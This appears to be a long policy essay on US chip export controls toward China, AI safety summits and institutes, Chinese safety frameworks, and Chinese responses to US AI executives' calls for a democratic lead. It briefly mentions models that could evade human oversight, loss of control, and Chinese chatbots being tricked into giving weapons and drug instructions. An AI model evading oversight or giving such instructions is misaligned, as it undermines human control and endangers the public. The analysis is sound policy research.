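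US officials wanted to restrict China's access to advanced computing "for its military modernization" and objected to AI surveillance of Chinese citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They also cited "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between its civilian and defence industries. The policy makes it hard to tell who will end up using a product, which helps explain why the controls also cover civilian buyers.

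A year later the bureau removed the condition on connection speed, which brought the A800 under control. The bureau kept the threshold score of 4,800 and added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A data centre chip with a score of 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Without this test, a buyer could have combined many smaller chips to get the same computing power. Exporters of some weaker chips could notify the bureau and wait 25 days for its answer.

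The 2023 rule also extended license requirements to dozens of other countries and to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) focused its military reasoning on frontier models, which officials thought had "the most significant potential for advanced warfare applications".

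### The diffusion framework and its withdrawal

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration tried to regulate where anyone could build the largest AI data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, though companies from eighteen close partners, such as Japan and Britain, could generally buy them without one. The existing strict rules still applied to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country received an allocation for 2025 to 2027 equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though approved data centre operators could buy more.

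The framework also restricted exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which thieves can copy. This restriction applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless their developers had published the weights. Foreigners could still use the most advanced American models through apps and programming interfaces.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Industry and US allies had protested before the decision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. The bureau formally removed most of the framework only in November 2026. The controls on China continued throughout. In May 2026 the bureau reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies abroad, a requirement dating from 2023, according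 to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

### Reversals on the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its score was 2,368, just under one of the lower thresholds, 2,400. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 after all, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

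The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, defended the July reversal by saying that the United States wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The aim was still to keep the American lead, but by selling China enough chips to discourage it from building its own while withholding the best ones. Chinese regulators then questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, which Washington was now willing to sell, and discouraged companies from buying it.

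The administration went further with the H200, a much stronger chip that scores about 15,800. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the exporter must certify that Chinese orders will not delay American ones. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026), a blog post by a data centre contractor, adds that the sales carry a 25 per cent tariff.

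A seller may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States. Officials said the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's in a way that would harm US security, and cited the need to maintain "technological superiority". Of these rules, the cap comes closest to writing an American lead into law, so it strongly supports the fear behind the frozen-lead claim. But the same rule let China buy chips it could not have bought legally the year before.

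### Remote access from November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, according to Introl.

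The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold is a combined chip score of 12 million, or about 760 H200s, far fewer than a laboratory would want for training a frontier model. The scores of linked data centres are added together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among them. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

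The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for American-owned buyers in those five countries. A Chinese reader could fairly cite this exception as an advantage for US cloud companies.

*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, calls the chips "super intelligence" chips but does not mention loss of control. Officials wanted to stop companies getting round existing restrictions and to protect national security. They also disclosed that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips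 in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen such a disclosure before. A critic who suspects economic motives could point to the Treasury's role, but the National Security Council's role fits a security motive just as well.

### Which reasons officials gave

| Measure | Military use | Keeping a lead | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Nuclear weapons design, missiles, electronic warfare | Officials noted China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | None |
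| October 2023 | Autonomous combat systems, targeting, cyberattacks | Officials cited a 2018 law that ties national security to US technological leadership | None |
| January 2025 | Military and intelligence applications | Leadership as a core national security interest | Help for amateurs making weapons; time to develop safeguards |
| January 2026 | No sales for military use | "Technological superiority" | None |
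| November 2026 (press release) | National security in general | Global adoption of American technology | None |

Officials gave safety reasons in the January 2025 framework. They worried that a model could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. They also quoted a presidential memorandum on AI, which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections. They argued that a staged release would give developers time to understand each generation of models and find safeguards before the most advanced weights and largest chip clusters spread around the world.

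But the framework slowed the spread of frontier AI to other countries without requiring American laboratories to wait for those safeguards before training the next model at home, which supports the biased-remedy claim. The officials had a reasonable defence. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so limiting where companies store them is a sensible precaution even if nothing else changes.

The withdrawal of the framework counts against the claim that AI safety is a pretext. If the US had needed safety arguments to justify holding China back, dropping them should have weakened its controls on China. Instead, the Trump administration withdrew the only rule with a substantial safety rationale, kept most of the restrictions on China and, in November 2026, added new ones without mentioning safety.

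### How narrow the controls are

After the first chip export rule in October 2022, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. That December China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization, where the United States answered that national security was not a matter for trade judges. Chinese scholars have also objected to the controls, including Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, who criticised the diffusion framework.

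American officials reply that the controls are narrow. Raimondo said in late 2022 that the United States was "not seeking a decoupling from China" but would not let China put cutting-edge technology to military use, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Commerce secretary to tout U.S. strategy to counter China*. When a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the 2022 rule was too broad, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it wanted controls "as focused as possible". Sullivan's best-known phrase for the policy was "small yard, high fence". In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, Sullivan (2023) denied that the controls were a technology blockade, as Beijing calls them, and said they covered only a narrow slice of technology.

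This is largely true of the products covered. The chip rules leave most of the semiconductor trade alone, and the 2023 rule exempts many chips that manufacturers don't design or sell for data centres. The reply is less convincing when it comes to users. Under a presumption of denial, a Chinese hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model faces the same likely refusal as a missile designer. The controls' geographical reach has also grown, from China in 2022 to data centres around the world in 2026. Morrison Foerster, whose clients have to comply with the rules, describes the controls as part of an effort to limit Chinese companies' ability to build frontier AI "for military and civilian purposes".

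The military motive may still be sincere. If the same model can plan logistics for a supermarket or an army, a government cannot keep it from the army without also keeping it from the supermarket. American officials can therefore be truthful when they say the controls are aimed at China's armed forces, and so can Chinese officials when they say the controls hold back the country's development. The dispute is then over whether the military danger is large enough to justify the harm to China's civilian economy, and the rules themselves provide little evidence that it is.

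The H20 and H200 sales make both accounts harder to believe in their simplest form. Officials who thought these chips would endanger American soldiers would probably not have allowed the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, and a government determined to hold China back above all else would not have allowed them either. The reversals look more like the result of a struggle inside Washington between people who want to deny China chips and people who want to profit from selling them.

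### Distillation and the charge of monopoly

Chinese laboratories can partly make up for their shortage of chips by distilling stronger models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to reproduce the answers. The weaker model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms of service.

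OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing laboratory Moonshot, drew a similar accusation. That September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026).

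China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused Washington of pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry". The prevalence of distillation hardly matters if Chinese laboratories did not do it, and it doesn't settle whether a particular laboratory broke a contract to get its training data. The American companies can provide better evidence, because large-scale distillation takes many queries and they can record who sent them.

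The charge of monopoly is weak if it refers to the companies' own rules. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with each other, and their bans on training rival models also apply to American rivals. The charge better describes what Chinese laboratories face, since the US government limits the chips they can buy or rent and now treats their study of American models as a security threat. Chinese critics can also point out that American laboratories trained their models on other people's work without asking. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

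Another argument against distillation concerns safety. A distilled model may learn a dangerous skill from the original without learning to refuse dangerous requests, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw them. American companies have a commercial interest in making this argument, but it may still be right. Researchers could test it by comparing how distilled models and the models they are suspected of copying respond to dangerous requests. If Chinese laboratories added strong safeguards of their own, the remaining complaint would be mostly about intellectual property and competition.

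The timing of the advisory encouraged suspicion. Within days of it, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for both a slowdown and continued chip controls. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Castillo and Chan that if the United States wanted China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute, the obvious question for Beijing was what that cooperation would consist of.

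### What the controls have done to Chinese computing

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The research group Epoch AI made this estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

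Comparing one pair of sites is not enough to measure the gap between two countries, especially when Chinese companies have also been renting chips abroad. The chip rules also did not cause all of the gap. Huawei would probably have trailed Nvidia without any controls, though the United States has made catching up harder by also restricting the machines that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.

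The controls have affected models less than hardware. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says the controls have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but that Chinese rivals are finding ways round them. Introl claims that the controls have widened the gap in compute. Both can be true, because distillation, rented chips and more efficient training can all help a laboratory with less hardware keep up.

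The November 2026 rule targets one of those workarounds. The Business Times reported that month, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The figure comes from unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in making the rule look harmful. If it is roughly right, the rule will slow a leading Chinese laboratory considerably, whether or not that was the intent.

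These figures support the claim that a pause would freeze the US lead more persuasively than any speech does. If every AI lab stopped today, China would be left with much less compute than the United States, and closing the gap after the pause would be harder while the export rules remained in force.

### China's own draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls of its own in Announcement No. 48. Of the 40 technologies in the draft, 23 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters.

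The draft closely resembles the American diffusion framework that Chinese scholars had condemned. One of the draft's thresholds for large models, 10^26 training operations, is the same figure that the Biden administration chose for model weights. Both governments exempted technology that developers had already published, and both let foreigners keep using advanced models through apps and programming interfaces. Chinese officials may have copied the threshold or found it convenient, but they clearly don't regard such a threshold as illegitimate in itself.

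The Chinese ministry said the controls would partly serve to prevent misuse, including by systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own and so threaten critical infrastructure, according to AsiaOne. That is closer to AI safety than anything in the US chip rules of 2022 or 2023. AsiaOne also described the draft as a way to limit transfers of tools that Beijing considers vital to its competition with Washington. Months earlier, Chinese authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to restrict foreigners' access to China's most advanced models. Foreign critics could call the safety reason a pretext with about as much justification as Chinese critics have for saying the same of American rules.

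China can still object to how the United States applies its controls. China's catalogue covers exports to every country, while the American rules single out a group of countries and their companies. Washington also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, and it acted four years before Beijing, which can therefore describe its draft as a response. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export, and the draft was open for public comment until 15 November. These differences support a complaint about discrimination, but not the broader complaint that restricting AI exports on security grounds is containment in disguise.

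Both governments have also used export controls to bargain. In November 2025 the United States suspended for one year a rule extending its trade blacklist to affiliates of listed companies, and in exchange China suspended new controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Neither government would have agreed to this if it had thought its own control essential to its security.

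## Who gets to define AI safety: summits, institutes and rival Chinese frameworks

Apart from the chip rules, which limit what China can buy, Chinese scholars and officials also complain about who decides what counts as an AI danger. They often describe this as a contest over discourse power (话语权, *huayuquan*), the ability to set the concepts, agenda and rules for discussing an issue.

### Discourse power

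The last character of the Chinese term for "discourse power", *quan*, can mean either a right or a power. DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), a Stanford University guide to Chinese technology policy terms, gives examples of both. Xi Jinping's usage was closer to the first sense in 2013, when he complained that major Western media controlled world opinion. The scholar Zhang Zhizhou preferred the second in 2017 because he thought China already had the right to speak and now needed influence. In technology policy, the term often refers to technical standards. Wang Xiujun, then deputy head of the Cyberspace Administration of China, told a standards committee in 2016 that "whoever sets standards has discourse power".

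Chinese interest in the subject is partly defensive, but it also reflects a wish for more influence. Wang, Pan and Li (2025) studied what affects China's discourse power in AI so that the country could gain a share of it in proportion to its national strength.

In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), Dong Ting of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues that scientists' warnings about AI rarely lead governments to cooperate because governments and companies now compete to define the risk. Scientists can measure the blast and fallout of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a takeover by machines. Whoever gets a definition accepted can therefore design rules to suit it.

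In Dong's view, American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Europeans prefer to talk about ethics, where they have regulatory experience. Dong applies the same analysis to China, whose officials call AI safety a "global public good", a phrase that challenges Western dominance. Dong also insists that solid technical research and practical safeguards remain essential however people define the risks, so the article doesn't support the claim that AI safety is a pretext for containing China.

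The description of the United States was already out of date when China Daily published it in September 2025, because the Trump administration had stopped emphasising existential risk. Not all the warnings come from people with American products to sell, either. Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Dong's argument explains why a government might stress one danger over another, but it doesn't show whether Yao is right.

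Dong would let different countries try different rules and learn from one another. That could work well for discrimination or the labelling of AI-generated images, since each country's rules mostly affect that country. It is less reassuring for loss of control, where the least careful country could endanger all the others.

### Who would bear the cost of a ban on open models

Once negotiators have named a danger, they must decide how to measure it, what level is unacceptable, who checks, and who must change their conduct. The effect of a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, for example, would depend heavily on how they measured the danger.

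If negotiators decided that the main danger was a terrorist downloading a model and stripping out its safeguards, they would probably measure how much each model helps with weapons and forbid developers to publish the weights of any model above a certain score. The testers would need secret knowledge about weapons, and the government institutes with the most experience of such tests are British and American. Most of the developers who had to change would be Chinese, because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed and could carry on as before.

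If negotiators worried more about a company hiding a flaw in a closed model, they would measure how much outsiders can inspect, and independent researchers anywhere could check. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have to give outsiders more access to their models, while DeepSeek would already meet much of the requirement.

In February 2025, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, defended open models in reply to Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, who has warned that publishing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but said their transparency helps people find problems, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Misuse and undetected problems are both real dangers. A Chinese reader can reasonably notice that Bengio's remedy would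 hurt Chinese companies more, and an American reader can notice that Fu's would hurt American companies more.

However, rules written in the West do not always burden China. If a treaty required safety tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, American companies would do most of the testing, because they have most of the compute. A Chinese laboratory that distilled a stronger model might stay below the threshold. The Biden administration's export controls on model weights used the same threshold, but they put the burden on foreigners because they restricted access to models instead of requiring tests.

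### Four summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit, which focused on frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited China over the objections of some British politicians. His predecessor, Liz Truss, wrote to him that "no reasonable person" expected China to keep to anything agreed there, the South China Morning Post reported. On the first day, China signed the Bletchley Declaration with the United States, the European Union and others. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Chinese delegation also asked for developing countries to have more say, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023).

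On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of "like-minded" governments, which produced a statement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies as participants, none of them Chinese. Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions. China's science ministry said afterwards that its vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, had attended the meeting, though he did not appear in the group photograph. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that the ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the testing proposal.

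Britain clearly kept China at a distance, but it is much less clear whether Britain denied China a place on the statement or China turned one down. The statement would have required little of Beijing, since each government was to ensure that frontier models developed in its country were tested under its own laws. China might have been warier of the plan to share results and develop common standards.

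The hosts of the Seoul summit in May 2024 again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, not the leaders' session, according to *The AI Seoul Summit* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by South Korea's presidential office. The same group had backed the testing statement at Bletchley.

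The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds for "severe risk", which included models that could evade human oversight. Chinese representatives attended the ministers' meetings, but China did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). This is the best evidence in the summit record that China chose to stay out. The countries named in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) include Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia, so China can't easily dismiss the agreement as purely Western. China could still have objected to the wording or to how the hosts drafted the statement.

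The positions changed at the Paris summit in February 2025. China sent a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, and signed the final statement along with about 60 other countries, according to RTHK (2025), Hong Kong's public broadcaster. The United States, whose vice president, JD Vance, had warned the summit against excessive regulation, did not sign. Neither did Britain, which complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. In China Daily (2025), analysts used the lack of an American signature to promote China's own governance proposals. China gave up very little by signing, because the statement called for AI to be inclusive, open, ethical and safe without setting limits on anyone. Still, its signature showed that Beijing is willing to endorse a text written at a summit with a Western host.

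India invited China to the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the plenary. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua served as the Chinese expert in one working group and suggested changes to the summit's final documents, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings and Side Events* (2026). The final declaration was non-binding and had 88 endorsers, including the United States and China, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

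The summits' focus had also changed by then. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift in New Delhi from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. China therefore signed most readily when the summits dealt less with frontier risk and it had a larger role in them. A sceptic could conclude that Beijing avoids safety commitments, while a Chinese diplomat could say that countries sign what they have helped to write. Because the summits' focus and China's role changed together, the record can't show which mattered more. However, China also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophe, and this weakens the sceptic's case.

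### The institute network and military AI

At the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

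Shortly before the meeting, Gao Longxu (2024) of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy predicted in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* ("Preview of the meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes") that it would bring some benefits, such as lower compliance costs and shared test data. But Gao also thought it would divide the world into a "core circle" of Western states sharing technology and an "outer circle" facing stricter checks. Gao expected that different requirements for different levels of model would help Western countries look like strict regulators, while non-Western countries would face more burdensome procedures when developing and using frontier AI.

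The prediction about camps has held up better than the one about barriers. The network's members call themselves technical organisations, and they have met to discuss how to evaluate models rather than which foreign models to admit. Gao's source for the barrier prediction was an article on European Union regulation, not on a network of testing bodies. China's government also favours sorting AI systems by level of risk, so Gao's objection makes most sense as a complaint about who sets the levels.

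DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes China as "left out" of the international network of AI safety institutes at the start. China had no national institute to send in November 2024, although the network accepted other offices with a government mandate. The lack of an institute became a weaker explanation for its absence from the network in February 2025, when China launched a counterpart. UK AISI (2026), Britain's institute, still does not list China as a member. It is unclear whether Beijing has asked to join.

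The members have removed "safety" from their network's name. They now form the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Their decision to drop the word suggests that the Western aim was not to own it.

On military AI, China joined the United States and dozens of other countries in a call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Zhu and Su Shi, who expressed suspicion of Western "soft rules" in a comment on that summit, were thus more distrustful than their government. China did not endorse the separate political declaration that the United States launched there, or the "blueprint for action" that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in September 2024, although Chinese officials attended the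 Seoul meeting. These refusals alone are poor evidence that China saw the texts as containment, because a country can have ordinary military reasons for refusing them.

### China's own definitions

Xi Jinping announced China's main alternative, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley and one day after Washington tightened its chip controls. In the text, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Beijing opposes "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI" and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". These clauses fairly clearly apply to the chip controls. It is more doubtful that they apply to a testing network, since a group can exclude China without obstructing Chinese development.

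Much of the Initiative would be unremarkable in a Western document. China wants AI to remain under human control, developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and major countries to be prudent with military AI. It also wants tests based on levels of risk, with different rules for each level. Gao worried about this kind of system when Western governments were going to design it.

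Other clauses bring Chinese interests into the definition. The call to make AI available on open-source terms suits China, whose companies publish their models. Beijing also opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' "social systems and social order", which makes protecting a government from political challenge part of AI governance. It supports discussions within the United Nations on a new international institution, where developing countries would have more weight than they had at Bletchley.

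Chinese writers have since described the Initiative in sharper terms. Tsinghua CISS's *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026) credits it with recognising that AI governance should not become an instrument of "technological containment", a phrase that does not appear in the original. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in September 2025 that AI governance must not belong exclusively to wealthy nations. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of China's own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

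Yet China does not make the containment argument in every forum. *Framing AI at the UN* (2026), a study of China's UN statements, found that its language about AI remained largely separate from its complaints about American hegemony. In those statements, China presented itself as a responsible leader and left out surveillance and enforcement.

### CnAISDA and the safety frameworks

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted alongside the Paris summit in February 2025. Its organisers called it China's version of an AI safety institute, but it works quite differently from the British one. Singer and colleagues describe a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. When they wrote in June 2025, the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website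 was only in English. Some of its members tested models, but the association itself did not, and its main job was to represent China abroad.

The English name puts safety before development, and the Chinese name reverses the order. The proposals its organisers handed out in Paris also differ between the two languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls for early warnings but does not mention thresholds. This may only be loose translation, but the difference matters because a threshold is what would eventually oblige a company to stop.

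Both language versions of the same document call for ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models. It is hard to see how anyone could do that once a model's weights are published, so the proposal is in tension with Fu Ying's defence of open models.

A Chinese national standards committee has also issued AI safety governance frameworks, the first in September 2024 and a second a year later. Both list loss of human control among the risks. They give Chinese companies guidance and Chinese diplomats a text to present alongside Western ones. Liu and Xu (2025), two scholars at a Chinese school of Marxism, make the diplomatic purpose explicit in *推进全球人工智能安全治理的中国方案及战略实践* ("The Chinese programme for advancing global AI safety governance and its strategic practice"), which presents the domestic framework as part of a "scientific programme" for the whole world.

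The first purpose is clearer in a January 2026 report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a member of CnAISDA. The academy's researchers argue that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" built into its development, and set out practical measures for companies.

### Political control or substantive risk work

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Western specialists have been too quick to find common ground. His main evidence is the standards for AI models that took effect in November 2025. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Violations of "core socialist values" come first among the 31 risks they must guard against.

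A body that helped draft the standards also helped write a set of sample questions that treat human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Two replied only with assurances about government policy. The third named some programmes but also praised the government's work.

In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville argued that Beijing also uses safety language to improve its standing abroad. According to an official expert commentary, one framework would help "gain international trust" and lay the foundation for Chinese AI to expand globally. He also found that simple tricks could get DeepSeek's and Alibaba's chatbots to give instructions for making weapons and drugs, and noted that Britain's institute considers open models especially hard to protect against misuse.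 Because open release is a national strategy, he doubts Beijing would reverse it for the sake of safety.

The evidence of political control is very strong because the standards themselves contain the requirements. The misuse tests were informal and their results may not apply to newer models, but they were a fair challenge to anyone who took Chinese regulation as proof of safe products. Neither finding rules out serious work on catastrophic risk, since a regulator can demand both censorship and tests for biological weapons and call both *anquan*.

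Colville was partly answering Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who see more substance in China's safety work. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese scientists have built tests for whether models help with chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed domestic safety commitments. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI whose official summary called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". Much of this was for a domestic audience, which makes it harder to explain as diplomacy.

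The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Singer and colleagues also think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions, and they admit that the quality of Chinese testing is sometimes unclear. But Colville doubts that sincerely worried scientists can push policy against the state's priorities, while Singer and colleagues think these scientists have already gained some influence.

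The most useful evidence would be a case in which Chinese regulators delayed a leading model because it failed a test for dangerous capabilities, even though the delay hurt Chinese industry. Neither Colville nor Singer and colleagues cite one.

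## Chinese reactions to AI company leaders who call for democratic dominance

American AI company leaders have been much blunter than the diplomats who draft summit declarations. Since 2024, several have argued publicly that democracies should lead in AI and that the United States should keep China from catching up. Their Chinese critics therefore have little need to guess whether they want to stay ahead. The critics disagree, with the Americans and with each other, about how that goal relates to the same leaders' warnings about AI.

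### The argument for a democratic lead

In July 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarian governments, with "no third option". The main danger he described was that authoritarian governments would take the lead. He asked for better security against theft, more data centres and power plants, and clearer rules on exports and foreign investment. He also wanted international norms for safe AI, which he thought would require continuing dialogue with China.

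Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further that October in "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about curing diseases and reducing poverty. In a section on peace, he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking tools. It would gain military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. It would isolate its worst adversaries until they were better off agreeing to "give up competing with democracies". Few serving American officials have described containment so plainly. But Amodei justified the strategy by the danger of authoritarian power, not by the risk of losing control of AI.

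In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Amodei responded with an essay arguing that export controls now mattered even more. He expected AI to surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead militarily. If it could not, only the United States and its allies would have them, and they might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Amodei said he wanted to prevent Chinese military dominance, not to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI, and he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. In an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards, he also said that R1 would generate information about biological weapons, a safety concern unrelated to which country is ahead.

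When the Trump administration asked for ideas for an AI action plan in March 2025, OpenAI instead used competition with China to argue for less regulation of American AI. It cited that competition as a reason to shield American developers from state AI laws and to let them train models on copyrighted work. OpenAI also called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and suggested that the United States and its close allies ban Chinese models that created security risks.

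In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms from using its models, wherever those companies operated. It said Chinese law could force them to share data or help the intelligence services, and they could distil its models or use them to advance China's military. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A company that cared only about sales would probably not have done this, although keeping its models from companies likely to distil them also protects a commercial asset.

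In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China's government with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He named that government as his main worry among those who might use AI to seize power, but he also listed democracies and AI companies. He still thought slowing AI down was unworkable.

That May, in a paper on who would lead in AI in 2028, Anthropic called the chip controls "incredibly successful" and attributed the near-parity of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in the controls, and distillation. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, disputes seven of the paper's assumptions. One is that everything will be decided in a short window before transformative AI arrives, a window that had already moved from 2026 to 2028. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls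 for extending lead* that by July Anthropic was urging Washington to tighten the controls again.

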